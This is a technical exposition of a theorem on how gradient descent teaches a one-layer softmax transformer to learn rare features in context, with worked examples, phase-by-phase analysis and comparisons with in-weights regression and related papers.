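A model that always answered zero would have a loss of 0.5. The untrained transformer does worse on rare queries because half of its answer is the label of the dominant feature, which is unrelated to the correct label. Rare queries account for about 83 percent of the total loss before training, but this is spread across 99 features, so each contributes less than 1 percent.

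A simple Q solves the task. If Q is σ times the identity matrix, identical tokens have a match score of σ and different tokens have a score of 0. The table shows the effect in the example.

| Match score σ | Attention on target, dominant query | Loss, dominant query | Attention on target, rare query | Loss, rare query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.13 | 0.5% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.007 | 3.6% | 0.58 |
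| 5 | 99.3% | 0.00002 | 43% | 0.20 |
| 8 | 99.97% | below 0.000001 | 94% | 0.002 |

At a match score of 2, the model answers queries about dominant features well but has hardly improved on queries about rare ones. Five tokens need a match score about 5.3 higher than 500 tokens do to receive the same share of attention. But a high enough score is enough for both, so one matrix can work for every feature. It is harder to show that gradient descent starting from zero reaches such a matrix.

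### The two theorems

In both theorems, O(…) means "at most a constant times …", where the constant does not depend on K or the target error ε. Both also require N to be at least poly(K), a fixed and fairly large power of K.

The first theorem concerns balanced features, whose probabilities are all of order 1/K. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss comes within ε of its minimum after at most

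T = O( K² log K / η + K log(K/√ε) / (εη) )

steps of gradient descent with learning rate η. The first term is the time it takes to raise the right feature's attention score from about 1/K to a constant level. The second is the time it then takes to bring the error down to ε. The minimum itself is of order e^(−poly(K)), which is practically zero.

In the second theorem, v₁ is dominant and all other features are rare. The error on the dominant feature comes within ε of its minimum after at most

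T₁ = O( log(1/√ε) / (εη) )

steps. For each rare feature k, the limit is

T_k = O( K² log K / η + K log(K/√ε) / (εη) ).

The minimum is again practically zero for every feature. By then, (1 − Attn_k)² is also at most of order ε in nearly all prompts, so almost all of the attention goes to tokens that match the query.

The bound on training time is the same for rare features as for balanced ones, up to a constant factor, even when a dominant feature takes up half of every prompt. That factor could still be large in practice, and the proof divides training into four phases for rare features, compared with two for balanced ones.

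However, the rare features may take much longer to learn than the dominant one. With K = 100, ε = 0.01, and η and all hidden constants set to 1, the upper limit is about 230 steps for the dominant feature and 115,000 for a rare one. These figures do not predict actual training times, because the constants are unknown and both formulas are upper limits, but they show that the theorem allows rare features to take 500 times as long. The theorem also does not cover arbitrarily small errors, since log(1/ε) has to be much smaller than some power of log K.

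The trained model also works for rules that it did not see in training, including rules that could not have occurred there, because the rule affects only the labels and the labels don't affect the attention. For a given w, the error is at most the length of w times the length of the vector Σ_m Attn_m v_m − v_k. If all prices were ten times higher than in training, the error in dollars could also be ten times larger, but the percentage error would stay the same. Huang and colleagues expect that a change in the inputs would require further training.

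### How long the prompt has to be

If the query's feature is missing from the prompt, the best the model can do is spread its attention evenly over the other K − 1 features. Multiplying the resulting loss by the probability that feature k is missing gives a floor below which the average loss on that feature cannot fall:

½(1 + 1/(K − 1))(1 − p_k)^N.

In the example, a given rare feature is missing from about 0.6 percent of prompts, and the floor is about 0.003. If prompts had 5,000 tokens instead of 1,000, the feature would be missing from about one in a hundred billion.

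The theorem does not cover the example of 1,000 tokens, because its proof assumes that the prompt length N is much larger than K³, which is a million when K = 100. Huang and colleagues need the number of copies of every feature to stay near its expected value in almost every prompt, which they get from a general inequality about random counts. With the probabilities in the example, that inequality guarantees at least one copy of each rare feature only when N exceeds about 78 million. A few thousand tokens would make a missing feature very unlikely, so the inequality is much stricter than necessary for that purpose. The proof doesn't show how short the training prompts could be before gradient descent failed.

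### The experiments in the published version

The theorems and their bounds are the same in the preprint and the published version, which adds experiments and a discussion of limits and practical uses.

In their experiments, Huang and colleagues used three features in a 16-dimensional space and prompts of 60 tokens. The features had probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 in the skewed setting and one third each in the balanced setting. The network was somewhat larger than the one in the theory, with a feed-forward part after its single attention head. They trained it for 400 passes over 300 generated prompts, using Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

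The error on the dominant feature quickly fell almost to zero. The errors on the two rare features fluctuated at first and took considerably longer to fall that far. In the balanced setting, all three errors fell together. By the end of training in both settings, attention was almost entirely on tokens that matched the query, for every feature.

This agrees with the theorem about the order in which the model learns the features, but it is a mild test of rarity, because a feature with a probability of 10 percent still appears about six times in each prompt and is the query in about 30 of the 300 prompts. With only three features, the experiment also can't show how training time grows with K. Huang and colleagues mention no separate test prompts, and a network with a feed-forward part might have memorised some of the 300 answers. The attention scores are therefore better evidence than the error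 curves, since the model could recall memorised answers without attending to the matching tokens.

The paper suggests considering stopping training early when the goal is to learn the dominant features quickly. This is risky when rare features matter, because a model that has stopped improving on common queries may have learned very little about rare ones.

Even a mild skew in input probabilities can slow training. In an experiment in *In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance*, training converged in about 384 epochs (passes over the data) when all inputs were equally likely, and in about 700 when half of the possible inputs were four times as likely as the other half, averaged over four runs.

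### When the prompt has no exact copy

Later work relaxes several of the assumptions. Yang, Huang and colleagues (*In-Context Learning with Representations*, 2024), two of whom co-wrote the original paper, call its mechanism "copy-paste" and object that real prompts are often too short to contain the query's token. They also object to assuming that features are perpendicular, because a d-dimensional space has room for at most d perpendicular features and vocabularies are usually much larger than d.

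In Yang and colleagues' model, the K possible tokens only have to be distinct. Each prompt contains noisy labels for N of them, with N much smaller than K, and the transformer has to predict the labels of all K. Every token has m fixed characteristics, and each prompt has its own m coefficients that turn these characteristics into a label. Yang and colleagues prove that gradient descent leads a one-layer transformer with several attention heads to perform ridge regression, which fits the coefficients to the labels in the prompt while penalising large coefficients. The wholesaler's model could then estimate the price of a valve spring from slips for other springs, if it had learned in training how the prices move together.

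A single head is generally not enough for this, because the weights it gives to the labels all have the same sign, and regression usually has to add some labels and subtract others. The proof uses at least as many heads as there are labelled tokens. In experiments with 200 tokens, 30 of them labelled, one-layer and four-layer transformers both approached the ridge solution. But the result has little bearing on rare features, because the training loss gives all K tokens equal weight and the same N tokens have labels in every prompt.

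*One-Layer Transformers Provably Learn In-Context K-Nearest Neighbor Prediction with Chain-of-Thought* (2026) covers a case closer to the lookup. The model selects the examples most similar to the query, one per step, and bases its answer on them. At each step, the attention on every example except the selected one shrinks toward zero. Attention concentrates the same way in the original theorem, but that theorem requires an exact match.

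### When some directions are weaker than others

Another group of papers replaces the fixed set of features with inputs from a Gaussian distribution, so no two tokens are identical. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2024), in *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning*, gave the first convergence proof for softmax attention with several heads. Their model learns several regression tasks at once, and each head comes to specialise in one. With H heads and H tasks, the model's error is about 1/H that of the best single-head model. But the inputs vary equally in all directions, so nothing in them corresponds to a rare feature.

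Inputs that vary more in some directions than in others are a closer match to rare features. In the model of Huang and colleagues, the average of (x · v_k)² is exactly p_k, the probability of feature k, so this probability plays the role that variance plays for Gaussian inputs with mean zero. The analogy is limited because a rare feature appears seldom but at full strength, while a direction with low variance is faintly present in almost every token.

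Mainali and Teixeira (2025), in *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, worked out the whole course of training for such inputs. They simplified the model by using linear attention, which leaves out the softmax. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the time it takes to learn a direction with variance s is proportional to

1/s².

If s is 1/K, this gives K², the same power of K as in the first term of the bound for rare features. If the variances were the probabilities in the running example, the weak directions would take about 9,800 times as long as the strong one.

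They also end up with a larger error. Once training has converged, the fraction of a direction's initial error that remains is

(s + S) / ((N + 1)s + S),

where S is the total variance over all directions. With N = 1,000 and the same variances, 0.3 percent of the error remains for the strong direction and 17 percent for a weak one. Prompts of 100,000 tokens would reduce the second figure to about 0.2 percent. Softmax attention on exact copies has no such handicap as long as a copy is present, because a high enough match score can push the attention on it as close to 1 as one likes.

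Boursier and Boyer (2025) gave the first convergence guarantee for softmax attention on Gaussian inputs whose variance differs across directions, in *Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime*. They call the data assumptions of Huang and colleagues restrictive. Their proof shows that, with long enough prompts, the final error comes as close as desired to the best achievable if the inputs vary at least a little in every direction. The proof gives no rates, so it doesn't establish how long the prompts must be or how much later the model learns the directions with low variance.

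He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, studied what several softmax attention heads learn to compute together. Some heads attend more to tokens that resemble the query, and others attend more to tokens that point the opposite way. The difference between the two groups' outputs approximates one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. When variance differs between directions, the heads also learn the pattern of variances and use a different step size for each direction, which can partly compensate for low variance in a direction.

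These convergence proofs all concern a single layer of attention. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) prove convergence for any number of softmax layers trained together on a finite dataset, using an optimizer they designed. But the linear rule in their setting is the same for all the data, so the network can store it in its weights and doesn't have to learn it from a prompt.

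## How does training teach attention to find a rare feature?

In the running example, one of the 100 features fills half of every prompt. An untrained transformer therefore answers a query about a rare feature mostly from the wrong tokens, with half of its attention on the dominant feature and only 0.5 percent on the rare one. Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent lowers the attention on the dominant feature and raises the attention on the rare one, largely in that order.

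### Two kinds of match score

For a query about feature k, training changes two kinds of match score:

A_k = v_kᵀQv_k and B_(k,n) = v_nᵀQv_k.

A_k is the match between the query and tokens that carry its own feature. B_(k,n) is its match with tokens that carry a different feature n. For a query about valve springs, A_k determines how much weight each valve-spring slip gets, and B_(k,1) does the same for each bolt slip, with bolts as feature 1. If the prompt contains N_n copies of each feature n, the attention score of the right feature is

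Attn_k = N_k exp(A_k) / [N_k exp(A_k) + Σ N_n exp(B_(k,n))],

where the sum runs over the other features. All the match scores start at zero, and they can become negative.

The features are perpendicular, so a gradient step on Q changes each match score only according to that score's own derivative. Only prompts whose query is feature k, a fraction p_k of the total, affect A_k and B_(k,n). Thousands of queries about bolts therefore leave the scores for valve-spring queries unchanged.

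### What one training step changes

The loss on a query about feature k, from the error formula of the previous section, is

½(1 − 2Attn_k + S), where S = Attn₁² + Attn₂² + … + Attn_K².

Suppose the match score with some feature n rises by a tiny amount δ. The softmax formula then raises Attn_n by Attn_n(1 − Attn_n)δ and lowers every other Attn_m by Attn_m Attn_n δ. The resulting changes in the squares add up to a change of 2Attn_n(Attn_n − S)δ in their sum, S.

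If n is the right feature, k, the loss therefore falls by

Attn_k(1 − 2Attn_k + S)δ.

If n is a wrong feature, the loss falls by

Attn_n(S − Attn_k − Attn_n)δ,

which may be a negative number, in which case the loss rises. Gradient descent moves each match score in proportion to these quantities:

A_k increases by η p_k E[Attn_k(1 − 2Attn_k + S)],

B_(k,n) changes by η p_k E[Attn_n(S − Attn_k − Attn_n)],

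where E averages over prompts. Huang and colleagues write the same updates in a slightly longer form.

The bracket in the first update is the expected squared error for that prompt, so the update to A_k is proportional to the product of three factors: how often the query is k, how much attention the right feature already gets, and how large the error still is. None of these factors is negative, so A_k never decreases.

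The match score B_(k,n) falls if Attn_k + Attn_n is greater than S and rises if it is smaller. In the example, S is about 0.25 before training. The dominant feature has an attention score of 0.5, so its match score falls. Any other wrong feature has an attention score of 0.005, so its match score rises slightly. This fits the error formula, in which stray attention adds less error when it is spread thinly.

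The updates for a given query feature also add up to zero. Softmax depends only on the differences between match scores, so raising them all equally would not change its output, and gradient descent never does so. When B_(k,1) decreases, the other scores increase by the same total amount.

With η = 1, the first step in the example lowers B_(k,1), the match score for the dominant feature, by about 0.00064. It raises A_k, the match score for the right feature, by about 0.00003, so the decrease is about 20 times the increase. Each of the other 98 match scores rises by about 0.000006.

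### Attention leaves the dominant feature

In the first phase, B_(k,1) falls from zero to −0.49 log K (natural log). In the theory, A_k and the other match scores stay close to zero during this phase.

Once the dominant feature has only a small share of the attention, the push against it is roughly p_k Attn₁², which shrinks quickly as Attn₁ falls. The pull toward the right feature stays at roughly p_k Attn_k, or p_k/K up to a constant. The two become similar in size when Attn₁ is about 1/√K, which corresponds to a match score of about −½ log K. The proof ends the phase slightly earlier, at −0.49 log K, so that the push is still larger than the pull by a factor of K^0.02.

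The smallest push during this phase is of order 1/K^1.98. Covering a distance of 0.49 log K at that rate takes at most

O(K^1.98 log K / η)

steps. In the example, the loss falls from 0.62 to about 0.50 if A_k stays at zero, which is no better than always answering zero. The whole first phase thus mostly removes the harm that the dominant feature was doing, and the model still knows next to nothing about where to look for the right label.

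### The pull toward the right feature takes over

In the second phase, A_k starts to grow faster than B_(k,1) falls. The pull is at least of order 1/K², and A_k has to rise to about 0.5 log K, so this takes at most

O(K² log K / η)

steps. The phase ends when the gap between A_k and B_(k,1) reaches 1.01 log K.

Huang and colleagues prove by contradiction that this gap comes mainly from a rise in A_k, not from a further fall in B_(k,1). Suppose A_k were still below 0.5 log K at the end of the phase. Then B_(k,1) would have to be below −0.51 log K. But once B_(k,1) has passed about −0.501 log K, it falls more slowly than A_k rises, by a factor of about K^0.01. While B_(k,1) fell the remaining distance, A_k would have risen by far more than 0.5 log K, which contradicts the assumption. B_(k,1) therefore ends the phase between −0.51 and −0.49 log K, almost where it began.

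### Growth that feeds on itself

The third phase takes A_k from about 0.5 log K to log K. The pull on A_k is proportional to the attention that the right feature already has, so each increase makes the next one larger. At the start of the phase that attention is of order 1/√K, and the pull is of order 1/K^1.5. The phase lasts at most

O(K^1.5 log K / η)

steps, which is much shorter than the limit for the second phase when K is large. The other match scores hardly change.

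This acceleration can't last, because the pull is also proportional to the remaining error. When stray attention is spread thinly, the pull is close to p_k Attn_k(1 − Attn_k)², which is largest when a third of the attention is on the right feature. Beyond that, the pull weakens because the shrinking error outweighs the growing attention. At A_k = log K, the attention score has reached a level that doesn't shrink as K grows, and the proof must bound the updates differently.

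The preprint's overview of the phases gives the end of this phase as O(K^1.5 log K / η), counted from the start of training. That appears to omit the time already elapsed, since the limit for the second phase alone is longer. The appendix correctly adds the end time of the second phase, and the theorem's total is unaffected.

### The error converges

In the last phase the model already looks mostly in the right place, and further training sharpens its attention. When the remaining error is of order ε, the pull on A_k is only of order ε/K. A_k still has to rise by an amount of order log(K/√ε), so the phase takes at most

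O(K log(K/√ε) / (εη))

steps. B_(k,1) and the other wrong match scores fall slightly throughout.

A_k never stops growing, because a softmax can't put all of its attention on one feature at any finite match score. But it grows more and more slowly, and late in training the number of steps needed to reach a given error is roughly proportional to one over that error.

### How the proof keeps track of so many scores

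Each phase involves K match scores that influence one another through the softmax. The proof handles them by induction over the training steps. It assumes that at a given step every match score for feature k lies within a certain range. These ranges limit how large or small each attention score can be, which in turn bounds the next update. The proof then shows that the match scores are still in range after that update.

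Prompts with unusual feature counts can change the scores in atypical ways, but the proof bounds their total contribution by a term that shrinks exponentially in N/K². At the prompt lengths the theorem requires, that term is negligible compared with updates of order 1/K² or 1/K³.

### A trace with 100 features

The table follows a query about a rare feature in the running example. It assumes that every prompt contains exactly the expected number of copies of each feature. It also holds A_k at zero during the first phase and B_(k,1) at −0.49 log K afterwards, with all other match scores at zero. The figures are illustrative, because the theorem is about large K and does not guarantee them at K = 100.

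| Point in training | A_k | B_(k,1) | Attention on right feature | Attention on dominant feature | Push against dominant, relative to pull toward right | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 20 | 0.62 |
| End of first phase | 0 | −2.26 | 0.009 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.50 |
| End of second phase | 2.30 | −2.26 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.43 |
| End of third phase | 4.61 | −2.26 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.14 |
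| A_k = 2 log K | 9.21 | −2.26 | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.00006 |

Pushing attention off the dominant feature frees about 40 percent of the total, but that attention spreads equally across all 99 rare features, so the right feature's share rises only from 0.005 to 0.009. That share has to grow by a further factor of 50 to reach about half.

The phases are less distinct at K = 100 than the table suggests. When the updates are applied repeatedly with η = 1 and the same expected counts, A_k is about 1.0 (0.2 log K) at the end of the first phase, rather than zero. The proof uses the factor K^0.02 to keep A_k small relative to log K, but this factor is only 1.1 at K = 100 and doesn't reach 2 until K is about 10^15. At realistic sizes, events still happen in the same order, but the boundaries between phases become sharp only in the limit of large K.

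The same calculation gives a rough length for each phase:

| Phase | What happens | Upper limit on duration, up to a constant | Approximate steps in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | B_(k,1) falls to −0.49 log K | K^1.98 log K / η | 15,000 |
| Second | A_k rises to 0.5 log K | K² log K / η | 6,000 |
| Third | A_k rises to log K | K^1.5 log K / η | 4,000 |
| Fourth | Loss falls to 0.01 | K log(K/√ε) / (εη) | 8,000 |

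The first phase takes nearly half of the 33,000 steps, but the loss falls little during it. It drops from 0.62 to about 0.53 in the first 2,400 steps and reaches 0.48 only at step 15,000. It is still about 0.42 at the end of the second phase, then falls to 0.13 in the third phase, which takes only 4,000 steps. Someone watching the loss on rare queries could easily conclude around step 10,000 that the model would learn nothing more. Wang, Yang and colleagues saw a similar flat stretch and sudden drop for single tokens in a language model, although their measurements don't show that the cause is the same.

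The last phase of training is slow. At a loss of 0.01, the right feature gets about 86 percent of the attention, and raising that to 99 percent takes nearly a million more steps at the same learning rate.

### Why a dominant query needs only the last phase

A query about the dominant feature starts with half of its attention on that feature. Every other feature has at most a tiny share, so training does not first have to reduce a large share elsewhere. The attention score starts at a constant level, which a rare feature reaches only at the end of the third phase.

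The pull on A₁ is also strong from the beginning. Half of all queries are about the dominant feature, half of the attention is on it, and the expected squared error is about 0.25. Multiplying these gives a pull of about 0.063, roughly 2,000 times the initial pull on a rare feature's A_k. In the example, the loss on dominant queries reaches 0.01 after about 80 steps, compared with 33,000 for rare queries.

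That gap of about 400 comes from two kinds of rarity. A given rare feature is the query 99 times less often than the dominant one, which slows its updates by a factor of 99. The remaining factor of about 4 comes from its scarcity within the prompt, so attention to it must grow much more. For large K, each kind of rarity multiplies the time a rare feature needs to attract a constant share of attention by a factor of order K, which is why the theorem's limit contains K².

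### Why balanced features skip the first two phases

When all features are about equally common, every attention score starts at about 1/K. The pull toward the right feature is of order 1/K², and the push against any one wrong feature is of order 1/K³. With exactly equal probabilities and K = 100, the pull is 99 times as strong as the push. A_k therefore grows from the first step, as it does for rare features in the third phase, and then the error converges.

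Skipping two phases saves little training time. With 100 equally common features, the loss reaches 0.01 after about 15,000 steps, compared with 33,000 for the rare features in the example. But each balanced feature is the query in 1 percent of prompts instead of 0.5 percent, which accounts for nearly all of the difference. For the same number of queries about the feature, having to overcome a dominant feature adds only about 10 percent to the training. A balanced feature avoids this step, but it starts with about a hundredth of the attention and has to build up the rest slowly. This explains how the theorem can give rare and balanced features the same limit, up to a constant, although they go through different phases of training.

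*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers* (2025) describes a similar two-phase training process when the rule that produces the labels is nonlinear. Attention to the target feature first rises rapidly, then converges to one while attention to irrelevant features decays more slowly and oscillates.

### Stages in transformers with several heads

The proof concerns a single attention head, and the query features don't compete for it because each has its own match scores. In a transformer with several heads, the heads have to divide the task among themselves. Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, studied how this happens. They trained small transformers to predict the next token in sequences where that token depends on three groups of earlier positions, each with a different amount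 of influence.

Early in training, all three heads attended mainly to the most influential group. One head then moved to the second group while the other two stayed, and later each head had its own group. When the researchers made the groups equally influential, the model learned in two stages instead of three. It learned one group first, apparently by chance, and then the other two at the same time. This parallels the difference between skewed and balanced features in the proof, where a gap between features produces separate stages. However, the weaker groups in this experiment are present in every sequence but have less effect on the answer, so they are more like the weak input directions of the previous section than like rare features.

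When the heads started with exactly equal weights, they stayed identical to each other throughout training, and the model learned only the most influential group. The single-head proof can start from zero weights because it has no other heads to distinguish. Its match scores separate from the first step, even when all features are equally common, because the right feature gets a different update from a wrong one.

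When Yüksel and colleagues reduced the dataset, the later stages of training also disappeared one after another. With 600 training samples, the model gave the least influential group very little attention even after it had begun to overfit. The proof by Huang and colleagues doesn't cover this effect because it assumes unlimited training data, in which case attention always learns a rare feature eventually. If a finite training set has only a few queries about that feature, the average that drives the first 20,000 steps of the example may be too noisy for the later phases to begin, or the model may fit those few prompts in some other way.

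## Does the proof show an advantage over learned weights?

Huang and colleagues prove that gradient descent can teach attention to find a rare feature, but they prove nothing about a model that stores its answers in its weights. Their proof therefore does not establish that in-context learning is "less sensitive" to rarity than learned weights. A simple calculation for the same features, which is not in their paper, shows that the weight learner also reaches near-zero error on rare features, and that rarity delays it less than it delays the in-context model.

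### One price list that never changes

Keep the K perpendicular features and their probabilities, but let the rule w stay the same throughout training. There is no prompt. The model is ordinary linear regression, with a vector of weights u and the prediction u · x, and training minimises

L(u) = ½ E[(u · x − w · x)²].

Let e_k = u · v_k − w · v_k be the error on feature k. Because the features are perpendicular, the loss is a sum of separate terms, ½p_k e_k², and each step of gradient descent shrinks every error as in the toy problem of Kunstner and colleagues:

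e_k(t+1) = (1 − ηp_k) e_k(t).

Every error shrinks toward zero as long as the learning rate η is below 2/p₁. When η is small, the time to reach a given loss is proportional to 1/p_k. In the running example, where one of 100 features makes up half of the data, a rare feature takes 99 times as long as the dominant one.

*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) derives the same formula for a model that predicts the next word from the current one. The model's inputs are one-hot vectors, which contain a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Like the features in the theorem, they are perpendicular and have length 1.

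The table compares the two kinds of learner in the running example, with a learning rate of 0.01. The regression starts from u = 0, and its loss is averaged over possible price lists. In the re-weighted rows, the loss on each feature is multiplied by 1/(Kp_k).

| Learner | Steps to a loss of 0.01, dominant feature | Steps to a loss of 0.01, rare feature | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, fixed rule | 390 | 38,700 | 99 |
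| Regression, re-weighted | 19,600 | 19,600 | 1 |
| In-context, new rule in every prompt | 8,000 | 3,300,000 | about 400 |
| In-context, re-weighted | 400,000 | 1,700,000 | about 4 |

The two learners' step counts are hard to compare directly because their tasks differ and they tolerate different learning rates. It is more informative to compare the ratio of steps needed for rare features to steps needed for common ones within each learner. A rare feature slows the regression only because it is the query less often. It slows the in-context model for the same reason, and also because the feature starts with very little of the attention in each prompt.

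Re-weighting removes the first kind of delay for both learners. In the regression it also allows a learning rate 50 times larger, because the dominant feature no longer limits the step size. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) finds the same pattern in a simplified classifier with two large classes and two classes a tenth of their size. With ordinary training, the classifier learns to tell the large classes apart first and the small ones last, while with re-weighting it learns all the distinctions at the same rate.

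### Comparing the formulas

For a small target loss ε, the regression needs about

log(1/(2ε)) / (2ηp_k)

steps. For a rare feature, this is of order K log(1/ε)/η. The theorem's limit for the in-context model contains K² log K/η and a second term that grows like 1/ε, so it is much larger. But it is only an upper limit, and a loose upper limit would look the same even if the model learned quickly.

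The update formulas are better evidence that the in-context model is slower. At first, each step raises the correct match score by an amount of order 1/K², so raising it by 1 takes on the order of K² steps. Late in training, the number of steps the in-context model needs to reach error ε is roughly proportional to 1/ε, while the regression needs only log(1/ε) because its error falls exponentially.

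All of this assumes plain gradient descent. If the features lie along the coordinate axes and every step uses all the data, sign descent reduces each error in the regression by the same amount per step, regardless of frequency. Kunstner and Bach study a less idealised case, in which both the words and the words that follow them have Zipfian frequencies with an exponent of 1. The number of steps needed to reach a small relative error grows almost in proportion to the vocabulary size under gradient descent, but only with its square root under sign descent. They estimate that sign descent needs about 100 times fewer steps for common vocabulary sizes. When the frequencies fall more steeply, sign descent scales worse than gradient descent.

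Sign descent can also introduce problems. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (2026) studies a model that trains on small batches and learns only how often each token occurs. Any batch that lacks a token pushes down that token's score. Under stochastic gradient descent, this push weakens as the token's predicted probability falls, but under sign descent it doesn't, so the score of a token that never occurs falls by the same amount at every step.

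### What the prompt adds

Unlike the regression, the in-context model can answer correctly under a rule it has never seen. Suppose the regression has learned one price list perfectly and the wholesaler then replaces it with an unrelated one. The regression's average loss rises to 1 on every feature, twice that of a model that always answers zero. The trained transformer's loss stays close to zero because it reads the new prices from the prompt.

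Training the regression on constantly changing rules would not help, because each feature's labels average zero over all possible rules. Without the prompt, a model can do no better than answer zero, which gives a loss of 0.5.

This advantage is large, but it is equally large for bolts and valve springs. On both, a model without access to the prompt cannot get its error below 0.5, while the in-context model can get close to zero. The model that always answers zero is also insensitive to imbalance in one sense, since its ratio of rare-item error to common-item error is 1. The theorem therefore shows that having the answer in the prompt is an advantage, but not that the advantage is greater for rare features.

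### How rare is rare?

In both the theorem for balanced features and the one for imbalanced features, the less common features have a probability of order 1/K. In the running example, a "rare" feature has a probability of 0.505 percent, about half the 1 percent it would have if all 100 features were equally common. The limit on its training time also has the same order in both theorems.

The two theorems differ in that one feature becomes extremely common, so the result is best read as showing that in-context learning can cope with a dominant competing feature.

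The regression handles a dominant competitor even more easily, because its error on feature k depends only on p_k. Whether the remaining data consist of one feature or 99 doesn't matter. Going from balanced features to the rare features of the example roughly doubles the regression's training time, from 19,600 to 38,700 steps, only because each feature is half as common. Perpendicular features protect both learners here, but the image classifiers in the literature on class imbalance lack this protection because their classes share weights.

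The constants in the theorem can hide large differences in training time. Suppose the dominant feature made up 99 percent of the data instead of 50. With K = 100, each rare feature would have a probability of about 0.01 percent, a hundredth of its balanced share. This still counts as order 1/K as long as the 99 percent stays fixed while K grows. But the early phases of training take time roughly proportional to 1/p_k², so they would last nearly 10,000 times as long as with balanced features.

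The theorem does not apply if a feature's probability falls faster than 1/K, as happens with steep Zipfian distributions. With a thousand features and an exponent of 2, the rarest feature has a probability of about 0.00006 percent, some 1,600 times lower than 1/K. A prompt would need about 1.6 million tokens to contain it once on average.

The update formulas suggest that the in-context model would cope worse than the regression as a feature became rarer. Halving the feature's frequency p_k doubles the regression's training time but roughly quadruples the time the in-context model spends on the early phases, because the feature is then half as common both as a query and in the prompt. If a feature is never the query during training, its match scores stay at zero and the in-context model never learns to look it up.

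*Provable In-Context Learning of Nonlinear Regression with Transformers*, which shares a co-author with the original paper, drops that paper's requirements that the rule be linear and the features perpendicular. But every feature still has a probability of order 1/K, none is dominant, and the proof relies on prompts in which the features are about equally represented. The paper therefore doesn't extend the result to rarer features.

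### When the prompt lacks the feature

An in-context model cannot look up a feature that is missing from its prompt. In the running example, a given rare feature is missing from 60 percent of 100-token prompts and 0.6 percent of 1,000-token prompts. A prompt needs about 910 tokens to have a 99 percent chance of containing that feature, compared with seven for the dominant feature.

With a 100-token prompt, even a model that always finds the right tokens when they are present has an average loss of at least 0.30 on rare features. More training cannot lower this minimum. The theorem avoids the problem by assuming that prompts are much longer than K³ tokens. The regression doesn't have this problem because it doesn't use a prompt.

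A prompt with no example of the correct label can be worse than no prompt. In the model of Chan and colleagues, the in-context predictor gives such a label only the small probability it reserves for every label. In their example with ten labels, that probability is 0.001, so the cross-entropy loss (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer) is 6.9. Guessing all ten labels with equal probability would give a loss of 2.3.

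### When the labels are noisy

The theorem also assumes that every copy of a feature in a prompt has exactly the same label, so a single copy is as good as 500. Now suppose that each label contains independent random noise with variance s. A model that puts all of its attention on the n matching tokens averages their labels, and the expected squared error of that average is

s/n.

A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 500 copies of the dominant feature and 5 of a rare one. The error is then 0.002s for the dominant feature and 0.2s for the rare one, a ratio of about 100. The average error for rare features is slightly higher, about 0.25s, because some prompts contain only one or two copies. Even with perfect attention, this gap remains however long training continues.

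Noise also adds to the difficulty in the Gaussian setting, where some input directions are weaker than others. He et al. quote a formula for the best one-step predictor that linear attention can learn, and they conjecture that several softmax heads come close to it. If the variances equal the probabilities in the running example and there are 1,000 tokens, noise with a variance of 1 raises the share of the initial error that remains from 17 to 28 percent in a weak direction, but only from 0.3 to 0.5 percent in the strong direction.

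In-weights learning can average over the whole training set, while in-context learning has only the examples in one prompt. The average of the two valve-spring slips that the clerk pasted in has a standard error of 71 cents, compared with the 18 cents calculated earlier for the thirty slips in the training data. As long as the price hasn't changed, a model that has properly learned from the thirty slips gives the better answer.

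### Experiments with unequal frequencies

*In-Context Learning with Hypothesis-Class Guidance* trains a transformer that receives a list of candidate rules, each of which labels every possible input as 0 or 1, followed by examples labelled by one of the rules. The transformer has to identify that rule and label further inputs. Training took about 700 epochs instead of 384 when the most common inputs were four times as common as the least common ones.

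The delay is noticeable for such a mild imbalance. The less common inputs still appeared 40 percent as often as they would have if all inputs were equally common. At that frequency, the fixed-rule regression would take 2.5 times as long on them, while the transformer took only 1.8 times as long. But the transformer had an easier way to handle rare inputs, because examples of common inputs can rule out candidates on the list, and the remaining candidates may all give a rare input the same label. The experiment also did not include a weight learner, so it cannot show whether imbalance slows in-context learning or weight learning more.

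In another experiment, *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) trains a single layer of linear attention to estimate a rule in ten dimensions. The model writes out several intermediate estimates before the final one. More intermediate steps normally help, but they made the results worse when training had under-represented some of the directions that mattered in the test. Although these are weak directions and not rare features, the result shows that an in-context learner can inherit a bias from skewed training data and then amplify it.

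### The case for the claim

The best defence of the claim is that a fixed rule is too easy a test for learned weights, because the regression has to learn each price only once. Suppose the wholesaler draws up a new price list every 100 training steps and the regression keeps training, with a learning rate of 1. Bolts appear as often as the dominant feature, and valve springs as often as a rare one. After each change, the loss on bolts falls below 0.01 within four steps, and it averages 0.013 over time. The loss on valve springs averages 0.39 and is still 0.23 just before the next change.

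The in-context model also learns valve springs late, but it only has to learn them once. After that, it can use a new price list immediately, for rare and common parts alike, as long as the prompt contains the relevant slips. Re-weighting would help the regression adapt faster, but the regression would still need retraining for each new price list. In-context learning has an advantage here that is specific to rare features, although Huang and colleagues do not make this comparison.

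Context also has an advantage when the weights have had too few examples to learn from. Chan and colleagues analyse this case with noisy labels. For an item with n training examples and C possible labels, the in-weight predictor's loss exceeds the best achievable loss by about

((C − 1)/2) × (log n)/n.

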